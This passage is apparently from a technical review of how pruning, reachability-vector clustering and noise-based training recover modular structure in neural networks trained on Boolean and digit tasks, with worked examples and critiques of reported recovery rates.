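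Pruning units first avoids both difficulties. It reduces the number of units but leaves the survivors fully connected, so a few densely connected units can compute the shared results. Link pruning then removes the connections those units do not need. With this order, the networks passed the separation tests, and their counts matched the three gates and the two. The conference slides by Patil and colleagues also pair unit pruning with reuse and link pruning with sparse connections.

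The evidence for pruning units before links is incomplete. Patil and colleagues compared link pruning alone with unit pruning followed by link pruning. This shows that pruning units helps, but not that pruning them after the links would fail. Their account of the early rounds, which they present as a hypothesis, makes such a failure plausible.

Forcing a network to use as few units as possible can also make sub-functions share units when they are separate in the function graph. When two sub-functions had most of their inputs in common, their hidden units often ended up in a single module, which Patil and colleagues attributed partly to unit pruning. The network needs fewer units if some of them serve both sub-functions.

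### Pruning near-copies

A newer method is aimed directly at redundancy. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) used small networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so each network draws one picture. Their main targets were a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The networks evolved on that site contain tidy, reusable parts. Ordinary training can reproduce the same pictures almost perfectly, but the resulting hidden units are tangled.

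The pruning method compares the activity of the units in each layer across the whole picture. When two units are more similar than a set threshold, it removes one at random and always keeps the other. It then retrains the network and repeats the process. In one example, this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer shapes and a consistent left–right symmetry.

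Do and colleagues also pruned networks to the same number of weights with three other methods, including lottery-ticket pruning, which removes small weights and restarts the others from their initial values. They then changed one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that passed. All three methods scored 0 on every picture, while removing near-copies always scored above 0, and better optimizers raised the score further.

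The score relies on an AI model's judgement, and it measures how well a picture survives small changes, not whether the units match known parts. The result also seems to conflict with the Boolean results, where removing small weights was enough to separate two independent halves. The two findings may be compatible, because a picture of a skull has no independent halves and its symmetry is a form of reuse. Removing small weights was also not enough on the Boolean function with reused gates until the surplus units were gone.

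## Finding modules in a pruned network

After pruning, the mere existence of a link between two units is informative, because the network could not lose many of its remaining links without performing worse. Patil and colleagues based their detection method on this. The method first groups the units within each layer by the later units they lead to. It then joins groups in neighbouring layers if they link almost only to each other, so a module can run through several layers.

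### Reachability vectors

Each unit gets a reachability vector, a list with one entry for every unit in later layers. An entry is 1 if at least one path of surviving links leads to that later unit, and 0 otherwise. Input units get vectors too, so the method can also group the inputs. Patil and colleagues hypothesize that units working on the same sub-function feed similar sets of later units and therefore have similar vectors.

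The method compares two vectors by their cosine distance. If unit i reaches oᵢ later units, unit j reaches oⱼ, and they have oᵢⱼ of these in common, the distance is

d(i, j) = 1 − oᵢⱼ / √(oᵢ oⱼ)

This measure is 0 if the units reach exactly the same later units and 1 if they have none in common. Do and colleagues also used a cosine measure to find the near-copies they pruned, but they applied it to the units' activity.

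The method groups units by agglomerative clustering. Every unit starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. With average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the average distance between a unit in one and a unit in the other. This produces one grouping for each possible number of clusters, so the method must then select one.

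### Choosing the number of clusters

Patil and colleagues make this choice with the distance score M, which adapts the modularity score Q to distances. They put the distances between all the units of a layer in a table and scale it so that the entries add up to 1. Let Aᵢⱼ be the sum of the entries between clusters i and j, and let sᵢ = Aᵢ₁ + Aᵢ₂ + … + Aᵢₖ be cluster i's total. Then

M = (A₁₁ − s₁²) + (A₂₂ − s₂²) + … + (Aₖₖ − sₖ²)

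Each bracket compares the distance inside a cluster with the distance expected if the distances were assigned at random. A good cluster has little distance inside it, so a lower M is better.

Take a layer of four units with the vectors 1100, 1100, 0011 and 0011. The distance is 0 within each matching pair and 1 between units from different pairs. The table lists every pair twice, so it has eight non-zero entries, each scaled to 1/8. If the matching units are together, neither cluster has any distance inside it, and each has a total of 1/2:

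M = (0 − 1/4) + (0 − 1/4) = −0.5

| Clusters | M |
|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | −0.5 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | −0.375 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | −0.25 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 0 |

The correct grouping has the lowest score, M. Splitting a good cluster raises M, and the wrong pairing scores no better than chance. For a layer of N units, the algorithm computes M for every number of clusters from 2 to N − 1 and keeps the number that gives the lowest M.

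### One cluster or all separate

That range excludes putting all the units in one cluster and putting each unit in its own cluster. Patil and colleagues left out these cases because M cannot be used to assess them. With a single cluster, A₁₁ and s₁ are both 1, so M is 0 whatever the distances are. With each unit in its own cluster, there are no distances within clusters, so M is minus a sum of squares. This is negative whenever the units differ at all, so full separation would beat a single cluster even in a layer whose units differ only slightly.

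The scaling is part of the problem, because it removes the difference between large and small distances. Two more layers of four units show this:

| Vectors | Distance between any two units | M for two pairs | M for three clusters | M for four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 1 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

The units in the top row have no connections in common, while those in the bottom row connect to mostly the same units. After scaling, the two tables of distances are identical, and so are all the scores. Patil and colleagues ran into this problem in a network trained on the function with a reused sub-function. Its four inputs clearly belonged together, but a few connections were missing, and M was lowest when each input was in its own cluster.

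They added a separability test, which uses the actual number of shared later units. If there are g later units and two units reach oᵢ and oⱼ of them at random, they should share about oᵢoⱼ/g. The two units are separable if they share fewer than this:

oᵢⱼ < oᵢoⱼ / g

The algorithm runs the test if the best number of clusters is 2 or N − 1, the two ends of the range. It also runs it if the lowest M is too close to zero, which means above −0.2 for Boolean functions and above −0.3 for tasks with handwritten digits. It makes two checks:

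- **Are all the units together?** The algorithm takes the split into two clusters and combines the vectors within each. If the two combined vectors are not separable, the whole layer is one cluster.
- **Are all the units separate?** The algorithm takes the split into N − 1 clusters, where only one cluster has two units. If those two are separable, every unit becomes its own cluster.

In the example with two matching pairs, the combined vectors are 1100 and 0011. The two groups share no later units, while 2 × 2/4 = 1 would be expected by chance, so they stay separate. The two identical units in each group share 2 later units, again with 1 expected, so they stay together and the layer keeps its two clusters.

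The test also correctly separates the four units with nothing in common, since any two of them share 0 later units, below the expected 0.25. The nearly dense layer is harder because the test gives conflicting results. Its two combined vectors each reach all four later units and share all four, exactly as expected, which suggests a single cluster. But any two individual units share 2 later units, below the expected 2.25, which suggests four separate clusters.

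Patil and colleagues noted that both checks can come out positive, in which case they take the more statistically significant result. That rule is hard to apply in this small example. The shortfall of 0.25 is tiny, but there is no chance variation to compare the other result with, because two groups that reach everything must share everything.

The test can also rest on very little evidence. Patil and colleagues model the number of shared units as a binomial variable. In this model, two groups that each reach two of four later units would share none of them by chance about 32 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger when there are many later units, but pruned layers are often small. Any layer with three or four units triggers the test automatically because every permitted number of clusters is at an end of the range. With two units, no number of clusters is permitted, so the test alone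 determines the result.

### Joining clusters across layers

The next step uses the direct links between neighbouring layers. Let eᵢⱼ be the number of links from cluster i in one layer to cluster j in the next. The two clusters become part of the same module if

eᵢⱼ / (all links from cluster i to the next layer) ≥ δ

and

eᵢⱼ / (all links into cluster j from the layer before) ≥ δ

Patil and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.9 for Boolean functions and 0.6 for the digit tasks. According to their conference slides, the algorithm starts at the input layer and works upwards.

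The two conditions correspond to the two properties the method is meant to detect, reuse and input separability. If two later sub-functions reuse an earlier one, its outgoing links split between them and neither receives 90 per cent, so the first condition fails and the reused sub-function remains a separate module. If two input-separable sub-functions feed a third, each supplies only some of the third's incoming links, so the second condition fails and all three remain separate.

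Output units follow a looser rule. An output joins a module in the layer before it if at least a fraction δ of its incoming links come from that module. Several outputs can therefore join the same module, even if each receives only a small part of the module's links.

The earlier function with four inputs and 16 outputs shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that pruning has produced a network that matches its graph exactly, with three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second:

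| Layer | Later units that each unit reaches | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 inputs | all 21 | one |
| 3 units | all 18 | one |
| 2 units | 8 outputs each, none in common | two |

All 12 links out of the input cluster go to the three units, which have no other incoming links, so these two clusters merge. The three units send only 50 per cent of their six links to each unit in the second hidden layer, which is too few for a merger. Each output joins the unit that feeds it. This produces three modules, one for the reused sub-function and one for each group of eight outputs.

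A single extra link can stop clusters from merging even when the clusters are correct. In the eight-unit example used for the normalized cut, a₁ and a₂ link to b₁ and b₂, a₃ and a₄ link to b₃ and b₄, and one stray link joins a₂ to b₃. If only these b units count as later units, the stray link changes the vector of a₂ from 1100 to 1110. M is still lowest for the correct two clusters (−0.45, against −0.37 for three). But only four of the five links from {a₁, a₂} now go to {b₁, b₂}, and only four of the five links into {b₃, b₄} come from {a₃, a₄}. Both shares are 80 per cent, so if the b units are hidden units, neither pair of clusters merges at the Boolean threshold, though both pairs merge at the digit threshold.

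The lower threshold suits a task in which pruning leaves more stray links, but it also makes it easier to merge parts that should be separate. For example, a sub-function used by two other parts could be merged with one of them if it sends 60 per cent of its links there.

### Which settings mattered

Patil and colleagues tried other ways of clustering the units before settling on this one. They trained and pruned networks of various widths and depths on their four basic functions, including the control. They then clustered the units using 40 combinations of settings, drawn from three distance measures, four kinds of linkage and four indices for choosing the number of clusters.

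| Index used to choose the number of clusters | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Distance score M | 0.99 |
| Silhouette index | 0.99 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index | 0.49 |
| Davies–Bouldin index | 0.49 |

The rates were the same for every distance and linkage they tried, including linkages that measured the distance between two clusters by their closest units, their farthest units or an average. Only the choice of index mattered, and a poor one halved the success rate.

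This is probably because pruning had already largely separated the modules. If two units reach the same later units, their distance is 0 by any of the three measures, so they merge early under any linkage, but deciding when to stop merging is harder.

The example with two matching pairs suggests why some indices are worse at this. The silhouette index measures how much closer each unit is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. It gives the correct two clusters a score of 1 and the split into three a score of 0.5, with the usual convention that a unit on its own counts as 0. The Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin indices both compare the spread inside clusters with the separation between them. In the example, the spread is zero for both two and three clusters, so these indices may have no sound basis for preferring the right answer. Patil and colleagues did not report why the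 two indices failed, but many clusters in a well-pruned network will consist of units with identical vectors, as in the example.

This comparison gives no reason to prefer M to the silhouette index, or cosine distance to the alternatives. Patil and colleagues chose cosine distance and average linkage because they expected both to work better with noisy vectors, and rejected Euclidean distance because the vectors are binary. These reasons are sensible, but the networks in the comparison were apparently too clean to test them. Patil and colleagues also tuned the settings on the functions they later used for validation, so 0.99 is not an independent estimate of how well the method works.

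### What the vectors leave out

A reachability vector records whether a path exists but not how strong it is. A link with a weight of 0.01 counts as much as one with a weight of 10, and a single path counts as much as 50 paths. The vectors also ignore the sign of the weights, so a unit that raises an output looks the same as one that lowers it.

Leaving out this information has some advantages. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can greatly change the normalized cut but not which units are reachable. Ignoring signs also helps when parts of a calculation work against each other. In one of the XOR networks described earlier, one unit adds to the output and the other subtracts from it, but they have the same vector and end up in the same module, as they should.

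The drawback is that a weak link can have a large effect, especially early in a deep network. Suppose a network has two separate halves, and each half has three more layers of two fully linked units after the layer in question. A unit in this layer reaches the six later units in its own half. If a weak link connects it to one unit in the next layer of the other half, it also reaches that unit and the four units beyond it, so its total rises from 6 to 11 of the 12 later units. Its distance from the units of the other half falls from 1 to 0.38, however small the new link's weight.

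The vectors also don't record where a unit's signals come from. In the terms used by Lange and colleagues, the comparison is purely downstream, although it uses links instead of activity. For example, a network might compute (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) with one hidden unit for each AND. Both hidden units lead only to the output, so their vectors are identical and the method puts them in one cluster, even though they share no inputs. The method does separate the inputs into {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, because the two pairs lead to different hidden units. To separate the hidden units as well, it would need a network with at least one more layer inside each half.

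In a dense network, every unit reaches every later unit, so all the distances between the vectors are 0. Patil and colleagues report an M of 0 in this case for any number of clusters. The method would return a single module even for a function with two independent halves, so it depends on pruning to remove nearly all the links that the function does not need.

Some evidence suggests that much of the structure pruning adds lies in the pattern of surviving links. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer, a large image classifier that contains a series of perceptron blocks with one hidden layer each. Zhang used absolute weights as link strengths and measured how far the normalized cut of these blocks fell below that of shuffled copies. Pruning 70 per cent of the weights with one method and then retraining raised this gap from 0.27 to 0.54. The gap was 0.33 when the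 shuffles kept the surviving links in place and rearranged only their weights. Zhang concluded that most of the added structure lies in which weights pruning removed.

Even so, reachability vectors would be of little use in such a network. Each block has 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs. If pruning removed 90 per cent of the links and the rest were spread evenly, about 31 paths would still join each input to each output. Almost every unit would reach every unit beyond the next layer, so the vectors would be nearly as uninformative as in a dense network. A method for networks of this size would need to keep the weights, or at least count the paths.

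Zhang also tested whether pruning, which had made the weights more modular, made the network's decisions simpler. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decision about that class while every other node stayed at its average activity. These sets contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes on average in the original network. They were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, in the four networks pruned with the same method to 70 or 90 per cent.

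## How recovery varies with depth, width, seed and the function itself

Patil and colleagues tested the full procedure, from training to clustering, in 36 trials (three widths, three depths and four seeds) on each of their four basic Boolean functions. The conference slides by Patil and colleagues give the totals:

| Function | Successful trials | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input-separable sub-functions | 36 of 36 | 0.90 to 1 |
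| One reused sub-function | 35 of 36 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Sub-functions that are both | 36 of 36 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Control, a single module | 36 of 36 | 0.90 to 1 |

The intervals depend only on the number of successes and the number of trials. When all n trials succeed, the lower end is the success rate p at which n successes in a row would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, so pⁿ = 0.025. For 36 trials this gives 0.90. The calculation treats all 36 trials as having the same chance of success, which may not be true of networks with different depths.

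The count for the reused sub-function also depends on how one scores a shallow network. A network with one hidden layer has one level too few for that function, and Patil and colleagues report that it recovers a single module. Each depth was used in 12 of the 36 trials, so if one hidden layer was among the depths, 35 successes are possible only if a single module counted as correct for those 12 networks. That seems a fair rule, but it makes the 12 trials easy to pass, because the method returns a single module for any dense network, including one that pruning left untouched. The 24 deeper networks would then have either 23 or 24 successes, and with 23 the lower end of the interval is 0.79.

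The control has the same weakness, since an unpruned network would also pass it. It is still useful, because pruning a network without separate parts could have created false modules by removing links unevenly, and this did not happen in any of the 36 trials.

### Each trial keeps the best of 70 networks

In each trial, which covered one function, architecture and seed, Patil and colleagues produced 70 pruned networks by combining 14 initial batch sizes for removing units (5 to 70 per cent, in steps of 5) with five for removing links (0.5 to 2.5 per cent). They looked for modules only in the network with the fewest remaining links. The 36 trials for a single function therefore involved 2,520 pruned candidates.

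Large initial batches for removing units, above 40 per cent, usually worked best. The algorithm halves the batch after every failed attempt, so it can still reach very small batches later.

Selecting the sparsest network doesn't use the function graph, so the test remains fair in that sense. But this selection hides much of the variation between pruning runs. If each run had only a 5 per cent chance of reaching the sparsest form of the network, and the runs were independent, at least one of 70 would reach it 97 per cent of the time. Real runs from the same seed share their initial weights and so are not independent, which probably makes the actual gain from repeating the pruning smaller.

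The recovery rates therefore show how often a seed leads to the right modules after an extensive search, and the rate for a single pruning run could be a lot lower. It would help to know how often the other 69 candidates contained the same modules as the selected one. If they often contained different modules, the choice of pruning steps would matter as much as the seed.

With four seeds per architecture, there is also little to go on when comparing one architecture with another:

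| Successes out of 4 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.19 to 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.40 to 1 |

Even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 40 per cent, and a single trial separates a rate of 0.75 from a rate of 1. The totals over 36 trials are much more reliable, but each covers only one function, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do on another function with a similar layout.

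### Depth

Depth had the clearest effect of the three settings. Patil and colleagues found high success rates when the network was deeper than the function graph. To study shallower networks, they trained networks with one to four hidden layers on a function with five levels. In this function, two input-separable sub-functions process the inputs, a third combines their results, and two output sub-functions both use the third's output.

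| Hidden layers | Levels, including inputs and outputs | Sub-functions found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | the two input-separable ones, with all the later ones merged into one module |
| 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | input-separable, intermediate and output |

The clustering method may be correct when it merges parts. The function can also be written as a graph with fewer levels, and a shallow network can only implement a graph of that kind. If the network has no layer for an intermediate result, no unit needs to hold that result, so there is no separate module for the method to find.

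This dependence on depth causes trouble for anyone who doesn't already know the function graph. A single module may be one indivisible sub-function, or several that the network had too few layers to compute in sequence. One could check by training deeper networks until the modules stop changing, but they may keep changing, because a deeper network can follow a different graph of the same function. Patil and colleagues list the dependence on initial depth as a problem for future work and suggest searching over architectures during training.

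Depth was a disadvantage in dense networks, where only those with one hidden layer passed the path-weight test. Pruning removed this disadvantage, and the more complicated functions needed the extra layers.

### Width

Most of the published rates pool all the widths, so they give little direct information about width. But the totals for the four basic functions show that no width in the range can have been much worse than the others on those functions. Three of the functions had no failures, so every width succeeded in 12 of 12 trials, and on the fourth, the reused sub-function, every width succeeded in at least 11 of 12. A width with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed in all 12 trials only about 3 per cent of the time.

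A likely reason is that unit pruning removes surplus units before clustering, so a wide and a narrower network could end up with the same few units.

The conclusion does not extend to networks that barely have enough units, because the function with the reused sub-function needs only a handful and a layer of 24 has many more than that. The totals also don't show whether width matters more on a harder function. A wide network gives the pruning algorithm more units to remove and more chances to remove the wrong ones, but we can't tell from the pooled rates whether this caused any of the failures on the other functions.

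### How often a result is reused

Recovery also depended on the function itself. For the function with 16 outputs, the success rate tended to fall as Patil and colleagues reduced the number of outputs fed by each of the two later gates from eight to one.

The number of links helps to explain the trend. If each of the two later gates feeds m outputs, keeping those gates takes 6 + 2m links, while connecting the outputs directly to the three earlier gates takes 6m.

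| Outputs per later gate (m) | Links with the two gates | Links without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 |
| 8 | 22 | 48 |

With one output per gate, the design without the gates uses fewer links, so a trial would count as a failure if the network had found that design. With two or more outputs per gate, keeping the gates uses fewer links. If pruning always found the network with the fewest links, recovery should jump between one output and two and then stay high. A more gradual rise would suggest that pruning often stops before it reaches the minimum, and that the right design is easier to reach when it needs far fewer links than the alternative.

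For the five-level function, the whole recovered hierarchy also matched the graph for the network's depth more often when more outputs used each output sub-function.

The method is therefore most reliable for results that many later operations use. An intermediate result used by only one operation may be just as meaningful to a person, but a unit for it is less likely to survive pruning. The repeated outputs in these tests make recovery easier, and a natural task may not use the same result many times in the same way.

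### Overlapping inputs

Recovery fell as two sub-functions, each with four inputs, shared more of those inputs. Patil and colleagues separately checked whether the method sorted the inputs into private and shared ones, whether it found the two output sub-functions, and whether every hidden unit belonged to one output module or the other.

All three had high success rates when the overlap was low. As the overlap grew, the method was less likely to sort the inputs correctly or find the two output sub-functions, and it often put the intermediate units into a single module. Using each sub-function fewer times lowered the success rates further.

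The clustering step itself can work despite a large overlap in inputs if each sub-function has its own units. Suppose two sub-functions share three inputs and have one private input each, and the later units form two separate groups of equal size, one for each sub-function. Each private input reaches only one group, and the three shared inputs reach both. The distance is then 1 between the two private inputs, 0.29 between a private input and a shared one, and 0 between any two shared inputs.

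| Grouping of the five inputs | M |
|---|---|
| each private input alone, shared inputs together | −0.33 |
| one private input alone, the other with the shared inputs | −0.23 |
| as in the first row, but with one shared input split off | −0.29 |

The correct grouping has the lowest score even without the separability test, so failures at this overlap probably come from how the network's hidden units are arranged. If the units in the first hidden layer contribute to both sub-functions, every input reaches both outputs, and the private inputs look the same as the shared ones.

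Patil and colleagues' published diagrams support this. In the most common result with three shared inputs, the inputs were sorted correctly, but the units in the early hidden layers tended to form one module. In other networks the inputs joined that module too. Deeper networks still separated the two output sub-functions in their later layers. Besides unit pruning, Patil and colleagues suggest another cause: some intermediate results may be useful to both sub-functions anyway.

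When the sub-functions shared all four inputs, the outcomes varied more. Some networks formed a single module throughout. Others had one module in the early layers and two in the later ones, which makes sense for two different functions of the same inputs. In some networks with two hidden layers, the first hidden layer had two clusters, one connected to only one output module and the other connected to both. Patil and colleagues could not match this structure to any valid graph.

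The experiment changes the number of inputs as well as the overlap, which shrinks the truth table from 256 rows to 16. The smaller function may need fewer hidden units, and that alone could lead the network to share them. Adding unrelated inputs to keep the total at eight would help separate the two effects.

### Failed trials that found another graph

Many of the failed trials on the five-level function ended with another graph that computes the same function, with more links than the original and, in at least some cases, more gates.

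A made-up function shows how this can happen. Let a and b be the results of two input-separable sub-functions, and let one output be true when a and b differ and the other when they are equal. The chosen graph computes two shared intermediate results, from which both outputs follow:

g = a AND b, h = a OR b

y₁ = h AND NOT g, y₂ = g OR NOT h

This takes four gates and eight links after a and b. A network could instead keep g and h for y₂ only, and compute y₁ from two gates of its own:

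u = a AND NOT b, v = b AND NOT a

y₁ = u OR v

The outputs are identical, but the second graph has six gates and 12 links. It has no reused intermediate sub-function, since g and h are now used only to compute y₂. A clustering method that described this network perfectly would find two separate branches and fail a test that requires a shared part.

The extra links in such a network are evidence that pruning stopped too early. The method has found the network's structure but missed the simplest structure of the task. The rates therefore probably understate how well the clustering describes a given network, though counting such trials as failures is right when measuring how often the whole procedure finds the intended parts.

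Extra pruning would not help where several graphs are equally economical, as they were when each output sub-function fed only one output. Patil and colleagues show two networks with three hidden layers that followed different graphs of this kind, and another such pair with four hidden layers. Neither network in a pair shows the true parts of the function better than the other. A researcher who trained only one of them could not tell that the other graph existed.

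### Learning rate and batch size

Recovery could depend entirely on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. For networks with two hidden layers of width 24, trained on batches of four examples, the recovery rate for the reused sub-function was 0.0 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 1.0 at 0.05.

Each of these rates comes from four seeds. If the learning rate made no difference, four successes and four failures would split with all the successes under one setting only about 3 per cent of the time. This is moderate evidence, and weaker than it looks because Patil and colleagues compared many settings. But they found that higher learning rates usually gave more successful trials across all four functions and all the depths.

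Their explanation is that low learning rates leave the networks under-pruned. After each removal, the remaining weights have to adjust, and small steps may not restore the accuracy within the allotted training. If they don't, the algorithm puts the removed units or links back. The final network then has more links than it needs, which can hide the function's parts or leave the network with one of the less economical graphs.

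High learning rates combined with small batches made training unstable, and the networks often failed to reach 100 per cent accuracy for every seed. Patil and colleagues therefore used high learning rates with large batches for the other Boolean functions.

They chose both this approach and the clustering settings after seeing results on the four basic functions. The later tests on reuse, overlap and depth are more independent, and they are also the tests where failures were common. If someone applies the method to an unfamiliar task and finds no modules, the cause may be a poor learning rate, so it would be worth trying several rates before concluding that the task has no parts.

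### Handwritten digits

Patil and colleagues also built two tasks from MNIST images to test the method on pictures. In the first task, the network receives two digits side by side and has to identify both, so the function has two independent halves. The network has 20 outputs, ten for each image. They made 1,000 examples for each of the 100 pairs of digits and used 80 per cent for training.

Patil and colleagues trained networks with two, three or four hidden layers of 392, 784 or 1,568 units, using four seeds for each architecture. They kept pruning each network as long as its accuracy stayed at 99 per cent or more. In 33 of the 36 trials, they found two completely separate modules, one for each digit. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that proportion is 0.775 to 0.982. An earlier version of their text gives 31 of 36, which hardly changes the conclusion, since the interval would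 be 0.71 to 0.95.

This is good evidence that the method can separate independent halves in a network with thousands of hidden units. But these halves are the easiest kind to separate, since they share no inputs or outputs. The result also doesn't show whether the method can find parts within the computation that recognizes a single digit.

The second, harder task used two images of digits from 0 to 7, each standing for a three-bit binary number. Three Boolean sub-functions used these bits to produce the outputs, so the network had to read both digits and then combine them. All the networks reached 98 per cent accuracy, which Patil and colleagues set as the limit for pruning. Their slides show networks with two to five hidden layers.

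| Part of the network | Success in finding the expected modules |
|---|---|
| Three output sub-functions | high |
| Two input-separable modules, one per digit | failed in shallow networks, high in deeper ones |
| Middle layers, sorted into the input or output modules | very low, even in deeper networks |

In the shallow networks, all the units in the early layers fell into one module. This didn't happen in the deeper networks, but one or two middle layers still formed a single module. Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks may need more layers to read each digit separately.

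Another possible explanation is that the network may start combining partial evidence about the two digits in the middle layers, before it has identified both. Training does not prevent this, because it uses only the images and the final outputs, not the three bits, and the network could still answer correctly. In that case the single module would accurately describe the network, and the function graph would be the wrong standard for those layers.

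Testing much deeper networks might help decide between these explanations. If they separated the middle layers, lack of depth would be the likely cause; otherwise, early mixing would become more plausible. So far, the method has found the beginning and end of this calculation much more reliably than the steps between them, which a person would find hardest to guess.

### Repeated runs in later studies

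As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated these recovery rates. Some later studies repeat training runs and examine the resulting modules, but they use different tasks and different ways of producing modules.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) studies networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn rewards, and shows results for two additional seeds in each of three environments. In two environments, modules for moving in different directions appeared with the same structure each time. In the third, two different structures appeared. One closely resembled the modules from the first environment. In the other, one action had lost all its links to the rest of the network, although the network could still choose it when the other actions' scores were low enough. Two seeds are too few to estimate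 a rate, but they show that the modules can depend on the run.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained separate networks on three families of tasks, each with several rules, and extracted a subnetwork for each rule. In all three families, the subnetworks were more accurate on their own rules than on the others. How well they performed on the other rules varied between families, which the paper attributes to how much computation the rules share. This fits the Boolean results, where sub-functions with more in common were harder to separate. Because the subnetworks were extracted using the known rules, the study doesn't test whether a method could find the parts without being given them.

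The Boolean tests did not examine the effect of the amount of training data, because every network could learn from the whole truth table. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) examined it using tasks in which each output depends on only one input. To separate such a task correctly, a network has to learn from examples that the other inputs do not affect that output. With a suitable penalty during training, networks found the modular solution, but the number of examples they needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A learner that knew the structure in advance could treat the task as a set of one-input problems and would avoid this growth.

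A truth table doubles in size with each added input, from 16 rows for four inputs to 256 for eight and more than a billion for 30. A function with 30 inputs could have parts as clear as those in the Boolean tests, but a network would be trained on only a small fraction of its rows. We can't tell from the published recovery rates how often the method would then find the parts.

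## Training methods that separate units without pruning

Researchers have changed training so that hidden units separate while the network is still learning, rather than pruning what it does not need after it has learned its task. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 do this with noise, a penalty on weights, and units that can move closer together or further apart. Their inventors tested each one on tasks with known parts.

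If a network trained with noise keeps two halves of a task apart, then separate wiring is possible for that task and the training method can find it. Unlike a successful clustering of an ordinary network, this is not evidence that ordinary training separates the halves, because the noise has produced a different network. Pruning has a similar weakness, but it at least starts from an ordinarily trained network. The only direct evidence about ordinary training comes from the comparison networks, which learned the same tasks without the added noise, penalty or movement and mixed the parts much more.

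### Noise that grows with activity

Training with random noise in the hidden units makes a network less likely to mix signals. A network that mixes two signals relies on the unwanted one cancelling later, but the noise does not cancel. In the earlier example of a mixed network, h₁ = x₁ + x₃, h₂ = x₁ + 2x₃ and y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂. If x₁ and x₃ are both 1 and each unit's activity varies randomly by about 10 per cent, the activities are 2 and 3, with typical errors of 0.2 and 0.3. The contributions of x₃ to y₁ still cancel on average, but the errors combine to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. With separate wiring, the typical error would be 0.1.

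Qian, Liang and Fiete tested this idea in December 2025 in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They added noise with a variance of σ²|h|^α to each hidden unit, where h is the unit's activity and σ sets the noise strength. The variance is constant if α = 0 (additive noise), proportional to activity if α = 1 (as in Poisson noise), and proportional to the square of activity if α = 2 (multiplicative noise).

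Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, with σ = 0.1. Each output was a different random curved function of one input. With α = 1 or 2, the network developed four separate channels. With additive noise or no noise, it did not form separate channels.

Additive noise fails because some ways of mixing do not make it worse. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds this much to the squared error:

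extra loss = σ² Σᵢ |hᵢ|^α (sum of squared weights out of unit i)

If α = 0, the extra loss doesn't depend on activity and is just an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. Take a network that copies two bits, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs. With separate wiring, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. A mixed network can use h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 without larger weights. A single ReLU unit can't output the negative values of h₂, so it needs a bias that raises h₂ to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/√2. The table gives the extra loss divided by σ², averaged over the four possible inputs.

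| Noise | Separate | Mixed, linear units | Mixed, ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson (α = 1) | 1 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In a control experiment, Qian and colleagues used multiplicative noise to train a linear network without biases to copy its four inputs to its four outputs. The network stayed densely mixed. The middle column helps explain why, since this kind of mixing carries no extra penalty in a linear network. They concluded that the nonlinearity and the biases are probably essential. However, the control differed from the main experiment in activation function, biases and task, so it can't show which difference mattered.

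Linear networks can also separate under special conditions. A network with a single hidden layer separated when it had Poisson noise and only one input was non-zero in each example. Mixing the inputs then adds noise because it activates units that would stay silent if each input had its own units.

The ReLU column has a limitation too, because it assumes only two hidden units. With a third unit, the network could carry the positive and negative values of x₁ − x₂ separately, and multiplicative noise would then add no more error than with separate wiring. The curved functions in the main experiment are probably harder to compute from mixed signals. A ReLU unit that switches on at some value of x₁ − x₂ puts a bend in the output that no function of x₁ alone has, so other units must cancel it, and they add noise of their own. Qian and colleagues derived the exact effect of the noise only for simple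 cases and used an approximation for nonlinear networks.

#### Counting modules from eigenvalues

Qian and colleagues counted the modules in a layer by comparing its units' incoming weights. They took the absolute values of the weights, scaled each unit's weight vector to the same length, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of units. They then formed a normalized Laplacian from these similarities, as in spectral clustering. Each eigenvalue near 0 corresponds to a separate group of units, and eigenvalues near 1 indicate no further groups, so the number of modules is the number of eigenvalues below the largest gap.

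Take four units, two fed mainly by x₁ and two mainly by x₂. The main weight is 1, and each unit also has a weaker link to the other input:

| Weight of the weaker link | Eigenvalues | Largest gap | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | after the second | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.33, 1, 1 | after the second | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.56, 1, 1 | after the first | 1 |
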